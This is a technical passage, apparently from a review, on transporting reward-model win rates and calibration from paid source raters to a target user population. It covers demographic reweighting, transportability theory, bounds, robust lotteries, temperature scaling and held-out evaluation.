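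Modelling groups separately before averaging also helps because each group's preferences are closer to a single scale than the whole population's are. People within a group still differ, so this reduces the error from assuming a single scale but doesn't eliminate it. If the target population's mix of groups changes, the developer only has to update the group shares, whereas a single reward model would need retraining.

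#### Groups without labels

Some methods look for groups that nobody has recorded. *MiCRo* (2025) models the population's preferences as a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models, each with its own reward, and lets the mixture weights depend on the prompt. Such groups might reflect differences in taste more closely than groups based on age or ethnicity do. But no census lists their shares, so the developer would have to estimate them from a sample of the target population.

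Finding the groups is also difficult. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, calls these mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze". *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify the distribution of tastes among annotators, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Recorded demographics avoid the problem because the developer knows who belongs to which group.

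### Win rates by country in PLURAL

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) provide group estimates for countries. They converted answers from an international values survey into about 500,000 synthetic preference comparisons, then fine-tuned a Llama model separately for each of five countries. In India, Brazil and Japan, people compared the fine-tuned model's answers with the original model's. In India and Brazil, people also compared them with answers from a model trained on Community Alignment, an existing dataset of human preferences.

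| Opponent | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Model trained on Community Alignment | 0.62 | 0.52 | – | 0.57 |

Neither of Brazil's results differed significantly from 0.50. That doesn't show that Brazilians differ from Indians, because showing that would require a test of the difference between the two countries.

The overall figure of 0.66 doesn't describe any particular population of users. Suppose a company gave each country its own fine-tuned model and had 80% of its users in Brazil and 10% in each of the other two countries. If the country figures held for its users, the fine-tuned models' combined win rate against the original model would be 0.8 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.71 = 0.61.

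Several features of the study make even that calculation optimistic. Agarwal and colleagues drew all the prompts from a pool of 36, chosen because the two models' answers differed most on an automatic measure of cultural values. They deliberately reported which answer evaluators considered more typical of their country's values, rather than which one they preferred, because the 176 evaluators were too few and too unrepresentative to stand for their countries. Of the 68 evaluators in India, 53 were men and 52 were under 30. Evaluators in each country also judged a different fine-tuned model, so the figures mix differences between raters with differences between models.

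The country figures also come from a regression with a random effect for each participant and each question. Converting its estimates into probabilities usually means setting those effects to zero, which amounts to averaging gaps. The resulting probability describes a typical participant on a typical question, and the share of all judgements would be closer to one half. If the random effects had a combined standard deviation of 1, India's 0.72 would correspond to a share of about 0.69.

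## What demographic matching leaves uncorrected

Demographic weighting and group models both assume that source raters and target users in the same cell make the same choices on average. When they don't, the corrected win rate is wrong even if every cell has the right weight. In the example with groups X and Y, which each make up half of the target population, reweighting gave 55% by averaging the source raters' 80% in group X and 30% in group Y. If 40% of target users in group Y would choose the first response, the true win rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%. The 95% interval around the weighted estimate runs from about 51.5% to 58.5%, which excludes the true rate. Recruiting more source raters would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

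### Why people in the same cell choose differently

Many source raters are crowdworkers or contractors. A 30-year-old graduate who compares hundreds of responses a week has read far more chatbot answers than most graduates of that age, and may notice padding that they miss. Unlike users, raters also often judge answers to questions they did not ask. Few studies directly compare paid raters with users of the same age and education, so the usual size of these differences is unknown.

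Raters may also have a guide that tells them to put accuracy ahead of tone, while users follow no guide. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that forced choices and time pressure also affect people's answers. Payment per comparison rewards speed, which could make raters less consistent without changing their tastes. If target users had the same tastes but twice the scale, the groups' rates would be 94% and 16% instead of 80% and 30%. The average would stay at 55%, because the groups are on opposite sides of 50% and the errors cancel. If both groups preferred the first response, the errors would add up.

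Many labelling projects also remove inconsistent raters. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this in the PluriHarms data, the majority's harm judgement changed for 18.6% of prompts. These were ratings of single prompts, so the figure can't be converted into a win rate, but it suggests that a screened pool can differ from the public even if its demographics match.

Finally, preferences can depend on traits that nobody recorded. Suppose that within group Y, 60% of frequent chatbot users prefer the first response, compared with 20% of everyone else. If frequent users make up a quarter of group Y among the source raters and half of it in the target population, the share of the group that prefers the first response is 30% among the source raters and 40% in the target population. This difference would explain the five-point error above.

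### When recorded characteristics are enough

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out a formal theory of when an investigator can carry a causal effect from one population to another, which they call transportability. In their first example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in every age group, and the investigator wants to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the investigator can average the Los Angeles results using New York's age shares:

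$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

The asterisk marks the target population, and $do(x)$ means that the investigator sets $x$ rather than observing it. Here $x$ is the pair shown to the rater, $y$ is the rater's choice and $z$ is the rater's demographic cell. If the developer assigns pairs at random, the formula gives the same average as post-stratification.

To decide whether the formula applies, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a selection diagram. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an extra node $S$ points to every variable whose causes might work differently in the two populations. Writing $s^*$ for the target population, the formula follows in two steps:

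$$P(y \mid do(x), s^*) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z, s^*)\,P(z \mid do(x), s^*) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

The first step is always true. The second requires two conditions:

- For a given pair and cell, knowing which population a person belongs to gives no further information about their choice.
- The pair on the screen doesn't affect the characteristics that define the cell.

Both conditions hold if the populations differ only in age and age is recorded. If the instructions differ, an arrow runs directly from $S$ to the choice, and no demographic weights can satisfy the first condition. An unrecorded trait such as chatbot use violates the first condition only if its distribution within a cell differs between the populations. If frequent chatbot users had made up a quarter of group Y in both populations, reweighting would have been correct even though no one recorded chatbot use.

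The second condition rules out weighting on anything that happens after raters see the pairs. To weight on response time, for example, the developer would need to know how quickly target users would answer the same pairs.

Weighting can also make a correct estimate worse. In Pearl and Bareinboim's second example, the investigator has recorded language skill, which does not affect the outcome but correlates with age, which does. New Yorkers might have better language skills because they are older or because they learn earlier. If the reason is earlier learning, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. Similarly, suppose group Y consists of graduates, and the target population has more of them only because its universities admit more people. If tastes depend on something unrecorded that is equally common in both populations, the unweighted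 70% is right and the weighted 55% is 15 points too low.

The recorded data fit both explanations equally well, so the developer needs outside knowledge or votes from the target raters to choose between them. Pearl and Bareinboim leave differences created by sampling, such as who signs up for rating work, to a related theory.

### How much demographics explain

Studies disagree about whether annotators' demographics affect their labels. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) describes the findings as mixed, with the clearest contrasts for sexist, offensive and political content. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) also notes that earlier studies found the most pronounced effects in subjective tasks, such as detecting toxic content. But when it added demographics to a model of individual annotators, it found no convincing evidence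 that they helped, according to *Who and What?*

Part of the disagreement comes from looking at average effects. *Who and What?* reanalysed four datasets of online comments that people had rated for hate speech, toxicity or offensiveness. In the two analysed in full, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but groups reacted differently to particular texts. In one dataset, POPQUORN, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. In the other, older annotators gave lower hate-speech ratings than younger ones if they were conservative but higher ratings if they were liberal, a pattern that an additive model of age and politics would miss.

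The paper also cites a study in which conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but rated text in African American English as more toxic. In a dataset with both kinds of text, the average effect of annotators' politics on ratings could be close to zero even though politics affected the ratings of each kind.

Statistical methods explain another part. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), which introduced the POPQUORN dataset, recruited annotators to match the US population on sex, age and race. The annotators rated offensiveness and politeness, answered reading questions and rewrote emails. The study found effects of age and gender. *Who and What?* did not find these effects in its own analysis, and suggests this is because it accounted for each annotator's individual habits. In POPQUORN's offensiveness data, 262 annotators gave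 about 50 labels each. If labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.05 with each other, treating them as independent understates the standard error of a group difference by nearly half.

Even large samples give unstable estimates of which groups react to which texts. *Who and What?* randomly split the 4,309 annotators of a toxicity dataset into two halves with similar demographics. Both halves had labelled the same items under the same guidelines, yet only about half of the clear effects appeared in both. The paper attributes this to variation within groups, but because the split was random, any difference between the halves arose by chance. This is a reason to be cautious about detailed group adjustments estimated from a few hundred raters.

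For chatbot conversations, the evidence is also mixed. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) describes a study in which annotators from two regions judged the safety of conversations differently. Petrova and colleagues found that age affected which language models people preferred. But in *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to chat with four models without knowing which was which, and a model fine-tuned to each person's earlier ratings did only marginally better than one fine-tuned on everyone's pooled ratings. This could be because tastes are widely shared, or because the method had too few ratings per person to learn from.

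These findings are compatible if demographics matter most when a response concerns a particular group or a contested value, and least when one answer is plainly better. A developer should therefore let group effects vary by type of prompt. A single age adjustment for all prompts could average out to zero and still be wrong for both political questions and recipes.

Group membership can also matter for a win rate even when it explains little of the variance in votes. Suppose groups X and Y are equally large, and 60% of X and 50% of Y prefer the first response. Group membership then explains only 1% of the variance in individual votes, because people within each group disagree so much. But the win rate would be ten points higher in a population of only X than in one of only Y.

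### Individual rating scales in PRISM

In *PEBS*, a single-author workshop paper from 2026, Arnav Raj studied how differently PRISM's participants used its rating slider, and whether demographics predicted those differences. One person might give most responses between 60 and 80, while another uses the whole range from 1 to 100. Raj trained a reward model on pooled comparisons and froze it, then modelled rater $j$'s rating of response $i$ as

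$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j r_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward and $\varepsilon_{ji}$ is random error. The slope $\alpha_j$ is the number of rating points that this rater gives per unit of reward, and the offset $\beta_j$ raises or lowers all of the rater's ratings equally.

A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage) pulls each rater's slope and offset toward the population average. Group models shrink their adjustments by the same rule.

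Raj tested the method on ratings by 1,394 participants that he had left out of the fit.

| Method | Typical error (root mean square, points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Reward model without rating calibration | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.58%, or about two points on the slider, compared with using one line for everyone. The improvement fell to 7.55% when Raj fitted the lines to earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, and to 5.88% when he tested them on whole conversations left out of the fitting. The last figure is a better guide to new conversations, because ratings within a conversation may resemble one another.

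With three ratings per person, the method did worse than using a single line for everyone. With five or more, it did better, whereas separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 to match the single line. Predictions got worse for about 28% of raters.

Raj then tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency predicted the fitted slopes and offsets. After correction for multiple tests, the only remaining link was between gender and the offset, with gender explaining 1.8% of the variance. With equal numbers of men and women, that corresponds to a difference of about three points on the slider. Demographic weights would therefore correct very little of the variation in how people use the scale.

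#### Why the offset cancels in a comparison

When one rater compares two responses, the predicted difference in rating is

$$(\alpha_j r_1+\beta_j)-(\alpha_j r_2+\beta_j) = \alpha_j(r_1-r_2).$$

The offset cancels in a comparison, so a generous rater and a strict one with the same slope would have the same win probability. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the rating error by 7.46%, while shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. Most of the 8.58% reduction therefore doesn't affect comparisons. On MultiPref, where annotators compared responses on a five-point scale, the method improved predictions by only 0.47%. Raj attributes this to ratings that don't fit the method's normal distribution, but the cancelled offsets could also have contributed.

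The paper also reports that log loss on held-out comparisons improved by 5.7% on average, though the median change was close to zero. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets on difficult pairs. However, offsets can't affect comparisons within one rater in a standard Bradley-Terry loss, so the gain must come from the slopes or from a different way of calculating the loss.

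The units could also affect the result. If the calculation used rating points directly as log odds, a predicted difference of five points would mean a win probability of over 99%. Small changes in slope could then greatly reduce the penalty for a few confident mistakes, but a single temperature might have done the same. A fairer test would fit a temperature to each method before comparing their losses. Until someone does this, the 5.7% is weak evidence that rater-specific calibration improves win probabilities.

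#### Rating scales and tastes

Demographics could predict what people like even if they don't predict how people use a slider. In the example with detail and warmth, Target 2's raters swap the source raters' weights. If both qualities vary independently over the same range, Target 2's raters give the same average rating as source raters with the same rating habits, but the slope of their ratings on the source reward is 0.8 instead of 1. Noise in the estimates for individual raters could easily hide that difference in slope, even though Target 2's raters reverse the source preference on pair B.

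Raj's demographic test supports measuring each person's rating scale separately. To find out whether a demographic group has different tastes, a developer would have to test whether its members choose differently on pairs of responses that trade one quality against another.

### Bounds on the target win rate

If the developer can't assume that people in the same cell choose alike, a range for each cell still gives a range for the overall win rate. Suppose the true rate in cell $c$ lies between $\ell_c$ and $u_c$. Then

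$$\sum_c t_c\,\ell_c \;\le\; W_{\text{target}} \;\le\; \sum_c t_c\,u_c,$$

where $t_c$ is the cell's share of the target population. If group X's rate is known to be 80% and group Y's lies between 20% and 50%, the win rate lies between

$$0.5 \times 80\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 50\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 \times 80\% + 0.5 \times 50\% = 65\%.$$

These bounds do not imply that 57.5%, the middle of the range, is more likely than either end. If the developer knew nothing about group Y, group Y's rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the win rate anywhere from 40% to 90%. Sampling error in group X's rate would add about 1.4 points at each end.

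The bounds are only as good as the range for group Y. The developer might base that range on how far source raters and users differed in earlier projects, or on a small number of target votes. If 40 out of 100 randomly chosen target members of group Y picked the first response, a 95% interval for the group would run from about 30% to 50%, and the overall win rate would lie between 55% and 65%. The width of the win-rate range depends on each cell's share multiplied by its uncertainty, so new votes are most useful in large cells with uncertain preferences.

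A developer who is reluctant to choose a range can calculate how far group Y's rate would have to move to change a decision. The earlier rule replaces an old answer only if at least 60% of people prefer the new one, which requires group Y's rate to be at least 40%. The developer can then judge whether a ten-point difference from the source raters is plausible.

For an average over many pairs, the range should describe group Y's average rate. Applying a separate worst case to every pair assumes that the source raters' errors are all in the same direction, which makes the range too wide if the errors partly cancel.

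### Robust lotteries and uncertain group shares

The bounds so far assume that the developer knows each group's share of the target population. *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses uncertainty about those shares when choosing between language models. A lottery here is a rule that picks a model at random with fixed probabilities. It is maximal if it wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any model or other lottery. A small change in the mix of groups can change which lottery is maximal.

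A robust lottery maximises the lowest win rate across a range of possible mixes. The range contains every mix within a total variation distance $\rho$ of the best estimate, so up to a fraction $\rho$ of the population can move from some groups to others. For a fixed pair of responses, the lowest possible win rate is

$$W_{\text{lowest}} = W - \rho\,(W_{\text{max}}-W_{\text{min}}),$$

where $W$ is the win rate at the estimated shares, and $W_{\text{max}}$ and $W_{\text{min}}$ are the highest and lowest group rates. The formula holds as long as the group with the highest rate has at least a share $\rho$ to give up. With groups X and Y and $\rho = 0.1$, the result is 55% − 0.1 × 50 points = 50%.

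Suppose language model A wins 80% of comparisons with model B in group X and 30% in group Y. As long as group Y makes up no more than 60% of users, A wins at least half overall, so the robust lottery always picks A. If the mix of groups could be anything, always using A guarantees only 30%, and always using B guarantees only 20%. Picking A with probability 0.6 and B otherwise guarantees at least 38% in either group against either opponent, counting a model against itself as 50%.

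Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), grouped by prompt language. The ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the lottery robust to every mix of languages divided it among four models. On held-out votes, robust lotteries raised the lowest group win rate and modestly lowered the highest ones. They had a similar effect across ethnic groups in the HUMAINE data.

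#### How often groups reverse a preference

Khalaf and colleagues also measured how often language groups preferred opposite models. The five most disputed pairs of models had reversal rates between 42% and 47%. These figures match the chance, calculated from the published vote counts, that two randomly drawn votes come from groups with opposite majorities. Two votes from the same group count as agreement, so the maximum is 50%.

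But these five pairs are weak evidence about how often groups' tastes conflict. They have the five highest rates among 253 pairs, and some of the language groups are small. The most disputed pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, had 54 English votes, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese. In four of the five pairs, English is alone on one side. If two models were evenly matched in every language, this would happen by chance about one time in eight. People writing in different languages may also ask about different things, so even a real reversal could come from the prompts rather than from taste.

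#### Unknown shares and unknown tastes

Uncertain group shares and unknown preferences within groups are different risks. Khalaf and colleagues define robust lotteries broadly enough to cover both, but their efficient algorithm and experiments vary only the shares and treat each group's observed preferences as correct. In the example, the two risks give different ranges.

| What is uncertain | Target win rate |
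|---|---|
| Neither | 55% |
| Group Y's share, between 40% and 60% | 50–60% |
| Group Y's rate, between 20% and 50% | 50–65% |
| Both | 44–68% |

Better population figures can narrow the uncertainty about group Y's share, but the developer needs choices by members of group Y in the target population to narrow the uncertainty about the group's tastes.

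## Combining the corrections and checking them on held-out target raters

A developer may have everything the separate corrections need: source comparisons with the raters' demographics, the target population's group shares, and a target sample. Before fitting anything, the developer sets aside some target raters with all their comparisons, for example 30 out of 80. The work then has four steps:

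1. Reweight the source raters or model their groups, which changes the reward gaps.
2. Refit the scale factor $k$ to the new gaps, using the remaining target raters.
3. If the attribute test rejects shared tastes, add taste coefficients and refit $k$ along with them.
4. Compare the predictions with the choices of the raters set aside at the start.

Reweighting comes first partly because it uses no target comparisons, which are the scarcest data. Doing it first also prevents a false positive in the attribute test. If older people like warmth and the source pool has too few of them, the unweighted gaps give warmth too little weight for the target population. The test would then show a taste difference that reweighting the source data could have corrected.

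With group models, the predicted win probability for pair $i$ is

$$\hat p_i = \sum_g t_g\,\sigma\bigl(k\,d_{ig} + c_1 z_{i1} + \dots + c_J z_{iJ}\bigr),$$

where $t_g$ is group $g$'s share of the target population, $d_{ig}$ is its reward gap, and the $z$'s are attribute differences. Without taste coefficients, only the first term in the brackets remains.

### Why the order matters

Pair D in the table is the earlier pair on which 80% of group X and 30% of group Y prefer the first response. On pair E, 80% of group X and 90% of group Y prefer the first response. Group X makes up 80% of the source raters and half of the target population.

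| Share preferring the first response | Pair D | Pair E |
|---|---|---|
| Source raters, unweighted | 70% | 82% |
| Source raters, reweighted | 55% | 85% |
| Target, if each group has the source raters' scale | 55% | 85% |
| Target, if each group has half that scale | 53% | 71% |

Reweighting changes how much each group counts, but not how consistently its members choose. If target raters have half the scale, the reweighted estimate is 2 points too high on pair D and 14 points too high on pair E. Multiplying each group's gap by 0.5 before averaging gives the exact rate for both pairs.

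A scale fitted before reweighting no longer fits afterward. Suppose target raters choose as source raters in the same group do, so that reweighting alone is correct. A developer who first fits $k$ to the unweighted gaps gets 0.84, because those gaps overstate the first response's lead on pair D. This $k$ partly compensates for the wrong mix of groups. If the developer then corrects the mix by reweighting but keeps the old $k$, the estimate for pair E is 81% instead of the correct 85%. Refitting after reweighting gives $k = 1$.

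Adding taste coefficients also changes the best $k$. For Target 2, the best $k$ is 0.66 by itself and 0.5 with a warmth coefficient. If the developer kept 0.66, the predicted win probability for pair A would stay 6 points too high whatever the warmth coefficient, because the pair's two responses are equally warm.

Extra variables can also do harm. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) recalibrated a GPT-5 judge's scores and measured how often the judge favoured the right response. Isotonic regression left the figure almost unchanged, at 66.5% compared with 66.3%. A boosted-tree model with additional variables reduced it to 58.8%, because it had learned patterns that held only in the calibration set. A few taste coefficients are far less flexible than boosted trees, but this result is still a good reason to add them only when the test shows they are needed.

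Fitting even one parameter can make predictions worse. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) fitted temperatures for a judge model on small selection sets and tested them on held-out judgements. Log loss improved from 0.496 to 0.304 on one benchmark but rose from 0.449 to 0.475 on another and from 0.192 to 0.216 on a third. The developer should therefore check each step by leaving out some of the fitting raters in turn. The raters set aside for the final test can't be used to make these choices. If the developer changes the model because of their answers, the next test needs new raters.

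### The share of excess log loss removed

Even a perfect model has a positive log loss, because it can't know which way an individual rater will go. The excess is the part above this minimum, and a correction's success is the share of the excess that it removes:

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{true}}}.$$

$L_{\text{true}}$ is the log loss of the true probabilities. $R$ is 1 for a perfect correction, 0 for a useless one and negative for a harmful one. The transfer index instead measures improvement over a 50–50 guess, so an uncorrected model can score well on it.

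| Log loss, averaged over pairs A, B and C | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected source model | 0.6829 | 0.6275 |
| Best single temperature | 0.6435 | 0.6114 |
| True probabilities | 0.6435 | 0.5368 |

For Target 1, the temperature removes all of the excess:

$$R = \frac{0.6829-0.6435}{0.6829-0.6435} = 1.$$

For Target 2, it removes about 18%:

$$R = \frac{0.6275-0.6114}{0.6275-0.5368} = \frac{0.0161}{0.0907} \approx 0.18.$$

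A temperature and a warmth coefficient together would remove all of it, given enough data. The uncorrected model has a lower loss on Target 2 than on Target 1, so we can't tell from the raw loss which population's predictions a temperature can fix.

#### Estimating the excess without the true probabilities

In practice, nobody knows the true probabilities, but pairs judged by two different target raters provide a substitute. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be their votes, each 1 for the first response and 0 for the second. If the raters are independent random draws from the target population, then

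$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat p - y_1)(\hat p - y_2)\bigr] = (\hat p - p)^2.$$

The average of this product over many pairs estimates the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. This error is also the amount by which the Brier score exceeds its lowest possible value, the average of $p(1-p)$.

For Target 2, the best temperature reduces the mean squared error by only 10%, from 0.035 to 0.031. The typical error on a pair falls from 19 percentage points to 18. This percentage reduction is smaller than with log loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily and so improves more when the temperature makes the model less confident. With 300 pairs judged twice, the standard error of the uncorrected figure would be about 0.013, which is small enough to show that the model is wrong but far too large to show an improvement of 0.004.

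### Checks on the held-out raters

The developer should report both log loss and the Brier score, because a few confident mistakes can dominate log loss. Calibration error alone should not replace either score. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) tests models that predict which of two machine-learning experiments will do better. Temperature scaling reduced one model's calibration error from 0.345 to 0.025, while its accuracy stayed at 54.53%. Its log loss fell from 1.525 to 0.685, barely better than the 0.693 it would get by always predicting 50%.

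#### Calibration by group and prompt type

A calibration curve compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. The curve can look good overall even when the predictions are too high for one group of raters and too low for another. In the next table, younger and older raters each make half of the comparisons.

| Predicted | Younger raters | Older raters | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
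| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Every prediction is 10 points too low for younger raters and 10 points too high for older ones, but these errors cancel, so the overall curve is perfect. If older people later make up 80% of users, pairs with a prediction of 0.70 will have a win rate of 0.64. Errors can also cancel between prompt types, such as recipes and tax questions, so the developer should draw separate curves for those as well.

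Separate curves need enough data. With 100 independent comparisons at a prediction of 0.70, the observed frequency has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so an error of 10 points would be barely detectable. For small groups, dividing the predictions into two or three wide ranges is more useful than dividing them into ten narrow ones.

#### Predictions on the wrong side of one half

The developer should also count the pairs for which the model predicts the wrong majority. For Target 2 this is one pair in three, both before and after refitting the temperature. Counting these pairs accurately takes many votes per pair. If 62% of the target population prefers the predicted winner, a majority of five random voters will still prefer the other response 28% of the time, so a count based on five votes would include many false reversals. The developer can reuse the earlier check for reversals,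 with about 100 votes on each of a few pairs, or use accuracy on individual choices as a rougher guide.

#### Intervals that resample raters

For confidence intervals, the developer uses the same resampling as for the standard error of $k$, but applies it to the held-out raters as well as the fitting raters. The model needs to be refitted in every resample. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, nominal 95% intervals that treated the fitted calibration curve as known contained the true value only 15–52% of the time. Refitting the curve in every resample, along with a correction for bias, raised this to about 95%. That experiment resampled prompts but not raters, because GPT-5 supplied every label. With human raters, the developer should resample both raters and pairs.

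Suppose each of the 30 held-out raters makes 20 comparisons, with the same within-rater correlation of 0.05 as before. Their 600 comparisons carry about as much information as 308 independent ones. For Target 2, the temperature would improve log loss by 0.016, with a standard error of about 0.011, so the test couldn't show that the temperature helped. Adding the right warmth coefficient would increase the improvement to 0.091, with a standard error of 0.024, so 30 raters are enough to confirm a correction this large.

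### Temperature scaling and human label distributions

Few studies have tested temperature scaling on a new rater population, but several have measured how closely the scaled probabilities match the distribution of human answers.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked language models to answer survey questions as members of groups such as Democrats or women. They then chose the temperature that brought the models' probabilities closest to the group's actual answers. The table gives the total variation distance between the two, averaged over questions about politics, values and books.

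| Model | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 |

Giving every answer the same probability would score 0.363. The GPT-4 result is a best case because the temperature was chosen using the true answers, and half of the distance remained even then. Asking GPT-4 to write out the percentages gave a better score, 0.229, without a fitted temperature. The model therefore had information about the groups that rescaling its probabilities couldn't recover.

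The Llama result doesn't show a limit of temperature scaling. A high enough temperature makes all answers equally likely, so the best temperature should score no worse than 0.363. Either the search covered too narrow a range of temperatures or some answers had a recorded probability of zero, which no temperature can change.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) fitted a separate temperature to each subset of test questions because a different population had answered each subset. For example, only fourth-graders had answered the fourth-grade questions. This study also fitted and evaluated its temperatures on the same data.

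#### Majority labels and individual votes

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compares a temperature fitted to single "correct" labels with one fitted to the distribution of human votes. The difference between their Brier scores against the votes is the "soft-label calibration gap", which appeared in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The gap was 0.002–0.003 for images and 0.045–0.134 for language. The language data came from ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another.

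Both methods use a single temperature, so this gap doesn't measure what temperature scaling leaves uncorrected, as the title implies it does. The design also favours the temperature fitted to votes. Dogah fitted it on half of the test set by minimising the Brier score, which he also used to judge the results. He fitted the other temperature on different examples by minimising log loss. A positive gap was therefore almost certain. The models were small, and three of the language results came from models with only 50–53% accuracy on a three-way choice.

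The error that remained after fitting to the votes is more relevant. On the language data it was 0.14 to 0.27, larger than the gap in every case. A perfect prediction of the vote shares would have had zero error.

The study supports fitting to individual choices instead of majority winners. For Target 1, the majority prefers the first response on pairs A, B and C, and all three source gaps are positive. If the developer replaced the votes with the majority winner, the log loss would keep falling as $k$ grew, and the predicted probability that the first response wins would approach 1 on every pair. Fitting to individual votes gives the correct $k$ of 0.5. One vote per pair is enough if there are many pairs.

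#### A test on 14 benchmarks

Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, compared language-model judges with the distribution of individual human ratings on 14 benchmarks. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.83. For their main judge, fitting one temperature reduced the average distance by 16%, from 0.565 to 0.476. Dirichlet calibration, the best of the other methods that adjust only the output probabilities, reduced it to 0.377. Their own method, which adjusts the model's internal activations, reduced it to 0.352. On one benchmark, the temperature increased the distance from 0.342 to 0.360.

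Dirichlet calibration gets much of its advantage from adjusting each rating category separately, for instance when a judge gives too many fours. A comparison between two unlabelled responses has no such categories, so Dirichlet calibration reduces to a single temperature for the same reason as Platt scaling. All the methods reduced the distance less on HelpSteer3, where people compared two answers to coding questions. The distance was 0.641 before correction, 0.608 with a temperature, 0.576 with Dirichlet calibration and 0.546 with the new method.

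None of these distances could reach zero, because each benchmark estimates the human distribution from a limited number of ratings. Lyu and colleagues also fitted and tested their corrections on ratings from the same datasets, so the error would probably be larger for a different population.

### When the responses change

A correction fitted to one language model's responses can fail on another's, even if the prompts, raters and reward model stay the same. With $k = 0.66$, the errors for Target 2 nearly cancel on an even mix of pairs A, B and C, but not on other mixes. Suppose the developer trains the language model against the source reward, and its new responses are more detailed but colder, as in pair B. The corrected model predicts that 58% of Target 2 will prefer the new responses, but only 38% will. Training makes this failure more likely because it pushes the language model toward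 responses that suit the source raters' tastes, including those that the target raters dislike.

Adding a warmth coefficient would help the correction stay accurate for longer, since it would then give the right probability for any mix of detail and warmth. It would still fail if training introduced a quality the correction doesn't cover, such as flattery. Roitman also warns that reward scores drift during training, which invalidates a mapping fitted to an earlier version of the model.

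*Causal Judge Evaluation* tested this problem directly by fitting a curve from a cheap judge's scores to GPT-5's scores on one Llama model's answers, then applying it to four other sets of answers to the same prompts. The average error was close to zero for a second run of the same model, a larger Llama model and a changed system prompt. For deliberately unhelpful answers, the curve overestimated quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary changes of model may therefore have little effect on the curve's accuracy, although GPT-5's scores are a poor guide to human raters' reactions.

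The study recommends collecting 50 to 200 labels for each new model and testing whether the average difference between outcome and prediction is zero. For win rates, the new model's response must always count as the first in the pair, or the errors will cancel by symmetry. At a win rate near 0.66, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an error of 9 percentage points with 200 independent comparisons, or about 19 points with 50. The developer should also check the average difference within ranges of the predicted probability. If the test fails, the study recommends refitting the correction or making no claim about the absolute level.

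### What to report and when to collect more data

A transported win rate should come with enough detail for a reader to judge whom and what it describes:

- the source and target populations, how the developer recruited the target raters, and the dates;
- the prompts and the exact versions of the language models that wrote the responses;
- the uncorrected win rate, the corrected one, and an interval that resamples raters;
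- the weights, $k$ and any taste coefficients, with the numbers of raters, comparisons and distinct pairs behind them;
- log loss and Brier score on held-out raters before and after correction, with an estimate of the share of the excess removed;
- errors by group and prompt type, and the share of predictions on the wrong side of one half;
- bounds on the win rate if some groups had no target votes.

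If the developer needs only one win rate, it is simpler to ask the target raters directly. For a win rate near 0.66, about 560 independent comparisons give a standard error of two percentage points. Fitting one temperature with a standard error of 0.1 takes roughly the same number. A correction is worth the effort when the developer will use it on many pairs that nobody has judged.

Direct votes can also be combined with corrected predictions. *Causal Judge Evaluation* adds the average error on the labelled items to the average prediction for all items. For Target 2, the temperature correction gives an average prediction of 0.678 and the average error is −0.014, which gives the correct 0.663, although the predictions for individual pairs are still wrong. This method requires the labelled pairs to be a random sample of all the pairs. Lyu and colleagues combined their corrected judge with human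 labels on 10% of the items in two datasets, which made the effective sample size 38–39% larger than with the human labels alone. The uncorrected judge added little or made the estimate less precise.

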